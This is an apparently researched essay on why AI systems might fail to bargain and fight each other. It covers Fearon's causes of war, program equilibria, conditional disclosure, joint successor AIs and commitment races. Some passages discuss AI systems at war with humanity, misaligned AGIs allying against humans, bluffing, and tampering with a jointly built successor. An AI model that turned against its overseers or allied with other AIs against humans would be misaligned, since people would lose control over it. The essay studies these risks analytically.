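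Less calculating bargainers can do better. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which people who talked before naming their prices gained more than the theoretical maximum. Some pairs told each other their valuations. In the paper's own experiment, the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. Because there were no values in between, the theorem did not apply, and perfect players could have completed every worthwhile trade. The participants missed some trades even after talking, because some people lied. AI agents that always told the truth might avoid much of the loss, but each principal would have a reason to prefer an agent that exaggerates.

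Full efficiency can also be possible under other conditions. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it can be achieved if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) show in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that, with two assets, it depends on who owns them. If one party owns both and they are worth more together than separately, full efficiency remains impossible. If each party owns one, it can be possible, because each may pay more for the other's asset than the other needs to give it up. A system with spare hardware and another with valuable training data might be in this position. The results are reversed for assets that are worth less together than separately.

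### Opening the code to inspection

AI systems may one day prove claims that people can only assert. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves. More simply, a company could already let an auditor confirm its stock levels or a competing offer. If A and B could see each other's valuations, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would no longer apply.

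But the party that discloses may end up worse off. In the game where only B knows its cost of fighting, suppose that cost is 15. If A doesn't know this, it demands 55 and B keeps 45. If A does know, it can demand 65 and leave B with 35, which is no more than B would get from fighting. Averaged over all B's possible costs, full disclosure would end the fighting and raise A's payoff from 51.25 to 60, but it would lower B's from 45.6 to 40. B therefore has reason to keep its code private unless A first guarantees better terms. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can make disclosure conditional in this way.

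Inspection also helps only if it reveals how B will bargain. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that current AI systems develop their strategies through training, and their developers have little insight into how they will pursue their goals. A would probably not find the smallest share B would accept written in B's code. A would also need to know that the copy it inspected was the one B would use. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects strategic pressures to be a further obstacle early in the development of such systems.

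### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Even with full information, A and B could fail to agree if they could not trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

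Suppose that whichever system attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, and that each side still loses 10 units by fighting. Each then needs at least 55 of the 100 units to prefer peace to attacking, so no division satisfies both. The numbers are the same as in the case of mutual overconfidence, but here neither side is mistaken. Fearon doubts that such a large advantage often causes wars by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology. A smaller advantage can still make war more likely by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

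An expected change in the balance of power can also make a fight rational. Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year, and each values next year's units at 90 percent of this year's. They could instead fight once for the entire future supply, which is worth 1,000 units today. Fighting would use up 100 units from each side, whoever won. Each has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year A would have an 80 percent chance.

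1. If B fights now, it can expect 500 − 100 = 400.
2. If B waits until next year, fighting will be worth only 200 − 100 = 100. A will then be able to keep B at 10 units a year, since a permanent supply of 10 is also worth 100.
3. Even if A gives B all 100 units this year, waiting is worth only 100 + 90 = 190 to B.

So B attacks to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Both would have preferred a permanent even split, worth 500 to each, but A can't commit today not to use its greater strength next year. Fearon notes that A might benefit from giving away some of the source of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

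The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. Computing capacity could also be a source of power, since a system that won more of it might be stronger in the next negotiation. According to Fearon, this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the odds of winning. A and B could probably avoid such an abrupt change by transferring computing capacity a little at a time.

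Some people who claim that rational agents never fight define rationality to include the ability to make binding commitments. This rules out commitment problems, but the claim then no longer covers systems that are very intelligent yet unable to make such commitments. Without enforceable agreements, even rivals at peace can lose resources. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions the continual losses from arms races.

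Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. If the 100 units were a single machine, giving it to A would leave B with nothing, and B would rather fight for an expected 40. He finds this explanation the least convincing, because the parties can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. A coin toss for the machine would be worth 50 to each. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. AI systems could easily draw lots, but the loser would still have to honour the result, so this solution also depends on commitment.

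### From war with humanity to war between AI systems

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. The paper leaves out vastly stronger systems, because they would lose so little by fighting that they would have no need to bargain. Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be especially serious: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared conventions for limiting a war. All three could also affect two AI systems, but to different degrees.

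Two AI systems would also find it hard to estimate their chances against each other. Test scores do not show how likely each side is to win, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new conditions. Both sides would have a reason to bluff. Some of Goldstein's other points apply only when one side is human, because two AI systems would probably run on similar hardware and make decisions at similar speeds, and neither would be likely to share the human assumption that AI can never be a serious opponent.

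Goldstein expects AI systems to gain on humanity as developers train them with more data and computing power and AI systems help to improve their successors. Between two AI systems, only relative gains matter, so the odds would stay even if both improved at the same rate. But developers upgrade their systems at different times, so two systems that were equal on average might keep overtaking each other, and each could have a reason to attack before the other's next upgrade. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous shifts, because rational parties may be able to adjust their bargain to gradual ones. A deal to limit upgrades would also be difficult, since it would change the balance of power.

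The lack of shared conventions is probably a less serious problem between two AI systems than between AI systems and humans. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars by respecting *focal points*, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own. Two AI systems would be more alike. Both might depend on data centres, for example, and each could offer to spare the other's.

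They might still not trust such an offer. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Fearon thought states could easily solve a similar problem by communicating. But with Goldstein's numbers, a side that planned an unlimited war would also promise restraint, because it would get 0.3 instead of 0.1 if the other side believed the promise.

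## Theory: agreements between agents that can verify each other

Fearon's gunslingers fight because neither can make a promise the other has reason to believe. Software might be able to make such promises. If A and B can each read the program that will decide the other's actions, each can make its own actions depend on what that program says. *Open-source game theory* studies such players, and many of its results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

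Suppose A and B have promised not to attack each other's servers. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves each with 1 instead of 3. If they played the game repeatedly, fear of retaliation could keep them cooperating. But *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

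### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that A and B no longer choose an action directly. Each submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other before it decides. This uses an old idea of von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both parties submit this program:

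- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two programs match, so both cooperate and each party gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. A is in the same position, so neither gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had found the same program in the 1980s.

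Neither party has to trust the other or care about its welfare, because the threat to defect is written into the code. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither party can gain by changing its program when the other will defect regardless. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if each party takes a definite action in an equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take those actions are in equilibrium too.

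Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld said that one extra space would be enough to break the agreement. So would rewriting the program as "if the two are different, defect; otherwise, cooperate", although it means the same thing. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a version written in C++ would defect against one written in Python.

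A and B could agree on the exact text beforehand, but sometimes their programs have to differ. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system with $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's donation. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They might well publish their code, since donors may demand it, but each fund's code may contain details of its own causes, so the two programs would not match.

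One could give each program a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. Checking the other program's text for friendly words is no better. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in an early programming tournament did this, and that the winner, as far as he remembered, contained the right words and defected anyway.

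### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do, not on how that program is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms it uses are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

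Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

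1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove a sentence of this form, it can also prove P itself.
4. So a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it, and both programs cooperate.

A formal system usually can't prove that if one of its own statements is provable, then it is true, even though one would expect this to hold. Step 2 can be proved for P because FairBot's code makes P true as soon as a proof of P is found.

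The same argument works for two differently written FairBots if P is the statement that both cooperate. They can be in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove enough of the same theorems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits unconditional cooperators. A peer therefore has to make its own cooperation conditional to get PrudentBot to cooperate.

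A search through all possible proofs could go on forever. Critch limited the length of the proofs, for example to a million characters, and showed that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have rebuilt the theory for resource-limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so errors in the proofs are very unlikely.

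### Running the other program

Proofs are hard to find if the other program is a large neural network. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if A's program runs B's, and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a small dose of unconditional kindness:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

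Suppose both parties submit this program and ε is 1 percent. A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain averages 100 programs. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the first, so both parties always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

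If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the defection. B gets 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 1.03, which is much worse than 3. In general, a constant defector gets an average of 1 + 3ε, so defecting is better than cooperating only when ε exceeds two-thirds. B's program can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

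The repaired programs can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with both if its test allows for the small chance that a simulating program cooperates with a constant defector. Only the program that demands an exact copy defects against all the others, and they defect against it. These results are encouraging because different developers might choose different methods without consulting each other. But they cover only four designs, and Oesterheld told AXRP that nobody has formally defined "robustness" in this field.

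Simulation becomes harder with a third party. If each program has to run two others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number grows exponentially. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help, because if A sees B defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether B defected unprovoked or was punishing C. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch of the simulation stops at the same depth. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

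### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's method works in any game, and it can support any agreement that gives each party at least the payoff it could guarantee itself if the others tried their best to hurt it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this payoff is 1. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*.

To support a given outcome, each party submits a program that checks whether the other parties' programs are identical to it. If they are, the program plays its party's part in the agreed outcome. If one differs, the program plays whatever most hurts the party that submitted the different one. A party that deviates gets no more than its guaranteed minimum, so it has no reason to deviate.

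The outcome need not be fair. If the shared program always cooperates when it acts for A but only half the time when it acts for B, A gets an average of 1.5 and B gets 3.5. This is still an equilibrium, because A would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

The same happens when A and B divide 100 units and each would have 20 without a deal. Both could submit the same program, which demands 75 for A and 25 for B if the other program is identical, and all 100 if it is not. Whoever deviated would get at most 20, so the 75–25 split is an equilibrium, and so is 25–75. Even demands of 40 each, which waste 20 units, become an equilibrium. In the ordinary demand game, either party could gain by asking for more, but here a party that tried would get only 20.

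Transparency therefore lets A and B enforce a division but does not determine which one, so they may still submit programs built for different divisions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves a parallel theorem for players who can condition their commitments on each other's, whether or not those commitments are programs. According to Duclaux and colleagues, company bylaws and government constitutions can also serve as "programs" if the other side can inspect them.

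### Disclosing secrets on conditions

In these games, each party knows what the other has at stake. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the theory to private information. In their model, each party submits a device that determines how the party acts and whether it reveals its private information, depending on the devices the others submit. A party can withhold information but cannot lie, because whatever it reveals is verifiable.

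In the earlier game where only B knows its cost of fighting, full disclosure would have ended the fights but left B worse off. With conditional disclosure, A and B could instead agree that A will demand 50 units plus a quarter of B's cost. B's device reveals the cost only if A's device is bound to this agreement.

There would then be no fights. A would get 52.5 units on average instead of 51.25, and B would get 47.5 instead of 45.6. B would do at least as well as before, whatever its cost. Even if its cost was 20, the highest possible, it would keep 45 units, the same amount A's original demand of 55 would have left it.

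DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which being able to disclose information can fail to help a party that can't attach conditions. Two countries dispute a territory, and only the second knows whether its army is strong or weak. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. The first could launch a sneak attack there, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't attack when both places are equally likely. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also discover the weak point. A strong country might therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that its strength, if known, would have prevented. With a conditional device, it could admit the inspectors only if the first country was bound not to exploit what they found.

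Under the folk theorem for these games, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets. These outcomes include ones in which nothing is wasted. The parties can therefore avoid two of the losses described in the previous section: those that arise because a party would lie, and those that arise because the truth could be used against it. In the earlier trading example, the seller with a cost of 40 and the buyer with a value of 60 could now trade at 50, and the 16 percent of possible gains that had been unattainable would become available.

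The remaining loss comes from secrets that a party cannot prove, such as how far it would go in a fight. The parties must also have settled on the same terms.

The simplest devices in the theorem cooperate only with a matching set of devices, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a version of Oesterheld's simulating program that discloses and cooperates if the others do. A cheat can exploit it slightly, because it sometimes has to cooperate without checking. By their formula, if it does so 1 percent of the time, the cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

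A party's code may also contain private information. If B shows A its program so that A can check the commitment, A may also learn B's cost of fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code that governs strategy from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer that releases only the agreed results and erases itself if a copy tries to send anything else.

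### Building a joint successor

Even with enforceable deals, A and B would remain separate and might have to bargain again whenever circumstances changed. A more complete agreement would be to build a new AI system that pursues both their goals, hand over all their resources to it, and shut themselves down. Neither would then have power of its own, so a future shift in the balance of power would no longer be a reason to fight. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a less drastic case, in which two countries share control of one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

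The usual proposal is for the successor to maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where the weights add up to 1. If the parties have the same beliefs and the successor can choose at random between plans, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. The parties can then bargain over the weights instead of over every decision the successor might face.

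Besides being Pareto-optimal, the successor must leave each party expecting at least what it would have without the agreement, so the disagreement point limits the weights. A successor that gives all the weight to A is Pareto-optimal, but B would never agree to build it.

Suppose the successor divides 100 units of computing capacity between A's projects and B's, and each party's utility is the square root of what its projects get. Without a deal, A would have 25 units and B would have 4, so their disagreement utilities are 5 and 2. A won't accept a weight below 37 percent, because its projects would then get fewer than 25 units. B won't accept a weight for A above 83 percent, because B's projects would then get fewer than 4.

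Within that range, the parties need a further rule. Nash's rule maximises (√a − 5)(√b − 2), where a and b are the units for A's and B's projects. This gives A 64 units and B 36, with utilities of 8 and 6. A successor will choose this division if A's weight is 4/7 and B's is 3/7. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 3 because A gains 3 from the deal and B gains 4, and the party that gains less gets the higher weight. If both had the same amount to fall back on, the weights would be equal.

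The weights are meaningful only relative to the scales of the utilities. If A doubled all its utility numbers, its weight would have to fall to 40 percent to produce the same division. If both parties valued units linearly and had equal weights, the successor would rate every division equally good, so the weights alone would not determine which one it chose. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to avoid this.

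A side with a better fallback gets a higher weight, so each has a reason to exaggerate what it could do alone. Inspection could expose a false claim, but it would not stop a side from actually building up its forces before the talks.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights work only if A and B have the same beliefs about the world. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

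If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But Alice and Bob could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Both prefer this bet, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights would never carry it out. It would halve the cake if Alice's weight was between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise give it all to whoever had the higher weight, whatever the colour.

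To settle the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot saw. Suppose the weights start equal and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores 20, so Alice gets it all.

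Desai and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal plan must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must shift its weights over time towards whoever predicted better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed.

Small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over time. If A thinks that the price of computing has a 60 percent chance of rising each month, and B thinks the chance is 40 percent, a single rise moves A's weight from 50 to 60 percent. Five rises in a row move it to 88 percent.

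Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a simple simulation where an agent moves across a grid. One principal wanted it to reach the first goal and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that moves failed 20 percent of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second goal, but after eight successes in a row it turned round and went to the first. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once.

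They also estimated what the losing side expected at each step. The second principal thought it had a good chance until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. A party in that position would be tempted to withdraw, so the agreement holds only if neither side can take its resources back. The joint successor removes later struggles over power only if the parties can solve the commitment problem once, at the start.

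Peers might also have little to bet on. If their beliefs differ only because each has seen different evidence, B's willingness to bet should make A wonder what B knows. Critch's proof assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Where one party knows more, he suggests the less informed one might give up some of its weight in return for the information.

### Applying the theory to trained networks

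Today's AI systems are mostly large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Those numbers don't include a utility function that engineers could copy out, multiply by 4/7 and add to another. Critch acknowledges that specifying even a person's utility function for a machine is "notoriously difficult".

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent systems would probably work out for themselves how to state their values formally, even if those values began as unreadable arrays of numbers. This might be true, but it assumes that such systems can solve a problem that human researchers have not solved. It also doesn't cover equally capable systems at or near today's level.

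Critch's answer is that the successor could learn the parties' goals by observing them, as in research on robots that infer what people want from their actions. This requires no explicit formula, but a party that knew it was being observed could exaggerate how much it cared. The parties could also negotiate over a written specification of the successor's behaviour, which DiGiovanni lists as a possible subject of AI bargaining. Developers already train models on such documents. A written specification would be less exact than a weighted sum, and the parties would have to trust that training produced the behaviour it described.

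Either side could also tamper with the successor while they were building it. *A Common-Sense Case* compares this to the risk of cheating in international treaties, which people sometimes conclude anyway. It suggests that cryptography might let the parties approve the successor only if it had the promised values. This would first require a way to recognise those values in a network.

Simpler agreements face the same difficulty. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, so FairBot would find no proof and defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

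Simulation avoids part of this problem, since one can run a network without understanding it. But A would need a complete copy of the network B was actually using, which few companies would give to a competitor, and A would have to run that copy many times. A real system might also notice some sign that it is in a simulation, which a simulated program in the theory can't do.

A looser alternative is to have a language model read the other side's code and judge what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of this kind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could be prompts that people write and language models carry out. These methods are practical but lose the guarantee, because a model can misread a program or a prompt.

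But cooperation may not require complete transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only roughly what their opponent is, for example that it belongs to the same family of models. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful strategies spread. So partial progress in inspecting networks could be useful.

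Some agreements don't require anyone to inspect the networks. If A and B place money or access to computing capacity under the control of a short program that both can read, such as a smart contract, that program can enforce the division whatever the networks would otherwise do. This could work for the 100 units, but probably not for the promise not to attack each other's servers, because an attacker would bypass the contract.

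## Theory: incompatible demands and ways to limit the damage

A smart contract can enforce a division only after A and B have agreed on one, and they can fail to agree even if both want a fair deal. In the earlier case, where A valued units linearly and B was averse to risk, Nash's rule gave A 66.7 of the 100 units, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gave B 38.2. If A demands 66.7 and B demands 38.2, the total is 104.9. Both get nothing in this case unless they agree, so they lose all 100 units if they can't settle the 4.9-unit difference.

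Both demands are based on reasonable axioms, and each party has picked the rule that gives it more. If each had picked the other's rule, their demands would have left 4.9 units unclaimed.

B could still settle for 33.3 units, which is better than nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's paper on coordination challenges explains why B might refuse. A party that accepts every offer will get poor ones, so B may be committed to rejecting any offer that falls below its own standard of fairness. Its developers could have built in this commitment, or B could have picked it up in training by imitating people who turn down unfair offers.

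### Why more intelligence may not help

A and B have what the paper calls a *mixed-motive coordination problem*, in which they must settle on the same Pareto-optimal outcome but prefer different ones. The paper's simplest example is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends would rather go to either concert together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the paper's version, the friends get more total enjoyment from the Stravinsky concert but share it more equally at the Bach concert, so each can appeal to a principle.

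The *prior selection problem* concerns an agent's prior, the beliefs it holds, expressed as probabilities, before it sees any evidence. In the earlier game where only B knew its cost of fighting, A thought this cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, so it demanded 55. If A's training had instead left it with a range of 20 to 40, A would demand 70, certain that B would accept. But if B's real cost is 15, B can expect 35 units from fighting, so it would accept the demand for 55 but fight over the demand for 70.

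According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, many priors are reasonable and no rule of rationality picks out one. In a neural network, the prior could depend on the random numbers that training started from, or on which opponents the system happened to meet. Two systems might still hold different beliefs after seeing more evidence, because the same record of past behaviour can fit several theories of what a rival will do next.

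A and B might try to solve the first problem by agreeing on a rule before they divide anything. But Nash's rule is worth 4.9 units more to A than Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so choosing a rule is a bargaining problem too. A higher principle for choosing between the rules would also favour one of them. The paper calls this regress "incompatibility problems all the way down", and choosing a prior leads to it too.

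The argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it could still make agreement more likely. A and B now disagree about only 4.9 units and would still lose everything if they failed to agree, so each has a strong reason to give way. But each also has a strong reason to expect the other to give way. According to the paper, advanced systems might look together for axioms that both find acceptable, but training isn't guaranteed to produce systems that reason like this.

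People raised in different places seem to learn different standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across the fifteen small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied in 2005. Two AI systems from different developers could differ at least as much, and researchers have tested clashes between different standards with trained agents.

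The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers might find it easier to agree than their systems would. Today's developers can't tell which bargaining rule will favour their own system, so they have less reason to disagree, and they can already see that a clash between their systems would be bad for everyone. They could agree on compatible training, test their systems against each other before release, or build one system together. This advantage would disappear once they could predict who would gain from each rule.

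### Chicken and the race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare to drive on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the following payoffs, with A's first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Driver A should swerve if driver B dares, and dare if B swerves. If A is unsure what B will do, daring is better when A thinks B is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. Suppose each driver thinks the other is 90 percent likely to swerve. Each expects an average of 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and each gets −9.

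A could avoid the guesswork by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window. B would then get 1 by swerving or −9 by driving straight, so B would swerve and A would get 5. But B can do the same thing, so each wants to do it first.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could get into such races. The argument applies to agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. These agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

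A commitment influences only those who know about it when they decide, so "first" here depends on what each side knows, not on clock time. If B locked in a demand yesterday and A locks in its own today without having heard of B's, neither has influenced the other, and the two demands may be incompatible.

Both would do better if they learned about each other before committing, but whichever waits may have to adapt to the other's demand, so each is tempted to commit before thinking it through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than Nash's solution would give as bullying, while the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution as the limit. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

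To avoid a clash, A could commit to demanding 60 percent unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda points out that B could exploit this escape clause by making a high demand, knowing that A would back down. A may therefore prefer a commitment without one.

One objection is that costly threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that few people can bind themselves to lifelong revenge, but an AI system might only have to alter its code. Its threats could also be easier to believe and harder to retaliate against. Still, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is optimistic about superintelligent systems, as its title suggests. Even if that optimism is justified, less capable systems might make dangerous commitments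 first.

### DiGiovanni's model

In DiGiovanni's June 2026 model, each agent eventually commits to a *program*, a complete bargaining procedure that can take the other's program into account. For example, A's program might demand all 100 units if it can prove that B's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least 50 and fight if B refuses. The model separates what happens before and after a moment T, when both agents first know exactly which program the other has committed to.

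1. Before T, each agent can restrict which programs it may use, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing better ways to commit.
2. At T, both programs are fixed and known.
3. After T, the programs report their demands and what each agent will do if bargaining fails.
4. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does what its program laid down for that case, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

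An agent can commit to part of its program now and leave the rest open. For example, A could rule out any share below 50 units today. It could also hand its later decisions to a successor trained on certain principles, or put a norm of impartiality into a specification that outsiders can audit. Such partial commitments let A influence B early while A is still learning.

Blocking incoming information can also help. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to B that the program binds it. B might use the delay to lock in a high demand, expecting A to adapt. If A visibly cuts itself off from news of B's commitments, B can't pressure A this way and has less reason to rush. But if B cuts itself off too, each may choose its demand without knowing the other's.

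The model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is fully credible. It therefore excludes the two main causes of war in Fearon's analysis, yet bargaining can still fail.

Standard game theory looks for an equilibrium between the two programs. In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that this assumes too much, because each agent must have chosen the best reply to the other's actual program. The agents may be unable to predict each other that well, and they can have a reason to avoid learning about each other.

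For example, suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units and each would get 20 without a deal. A has registered its program on a server that B can read before choosing its own. B suspects that A's program demands 70 from anyone who has looked, since a party that looks first probably intends to adapt. If so, looking would guarantee B 30 units. If B doesn't look and demands 50, it gets 50 if A's program accepts and 20 if it doesn't. If B thinks these outcomes are equally likely, not looking is worth 35 on average, so B takes the risk. If A's program turns out to demand 70 from everyone, both end up with 20.

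B could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But A's program might then demand more from programs of that type, so B would have the same problem.

A and B might also reach matching demands because they reason alike. DiGiovanni doubts that rationality is enough, because rational agents can still differ in how they model a situation and which evidence they notice. More plausibly, there are several clusters of similar agents, and agents predict each other well only within a cluster. Copies of one model may belong to the same cluster, so the danger of incompatible demands is probably greater between peers from different developers.

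Past behaviour is also a weak guide, because earlier disputes may have had lower stakes or a court to settle them, and the other agent may have changed its expectations since. These problems do not mean that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. DiGiovanni proposes analysing what agents would plausibly believe about each other, and what they would do given those beliefs, instead of searching for an equilibrium.

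### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

If A and B can't be sure their demands will be compatible, each needs a way to respond to a demand it considers unfair. B could always give in, but this would encourage A to ask for more. If B never gave in, every honest disagreement about fairness would end without a deal.

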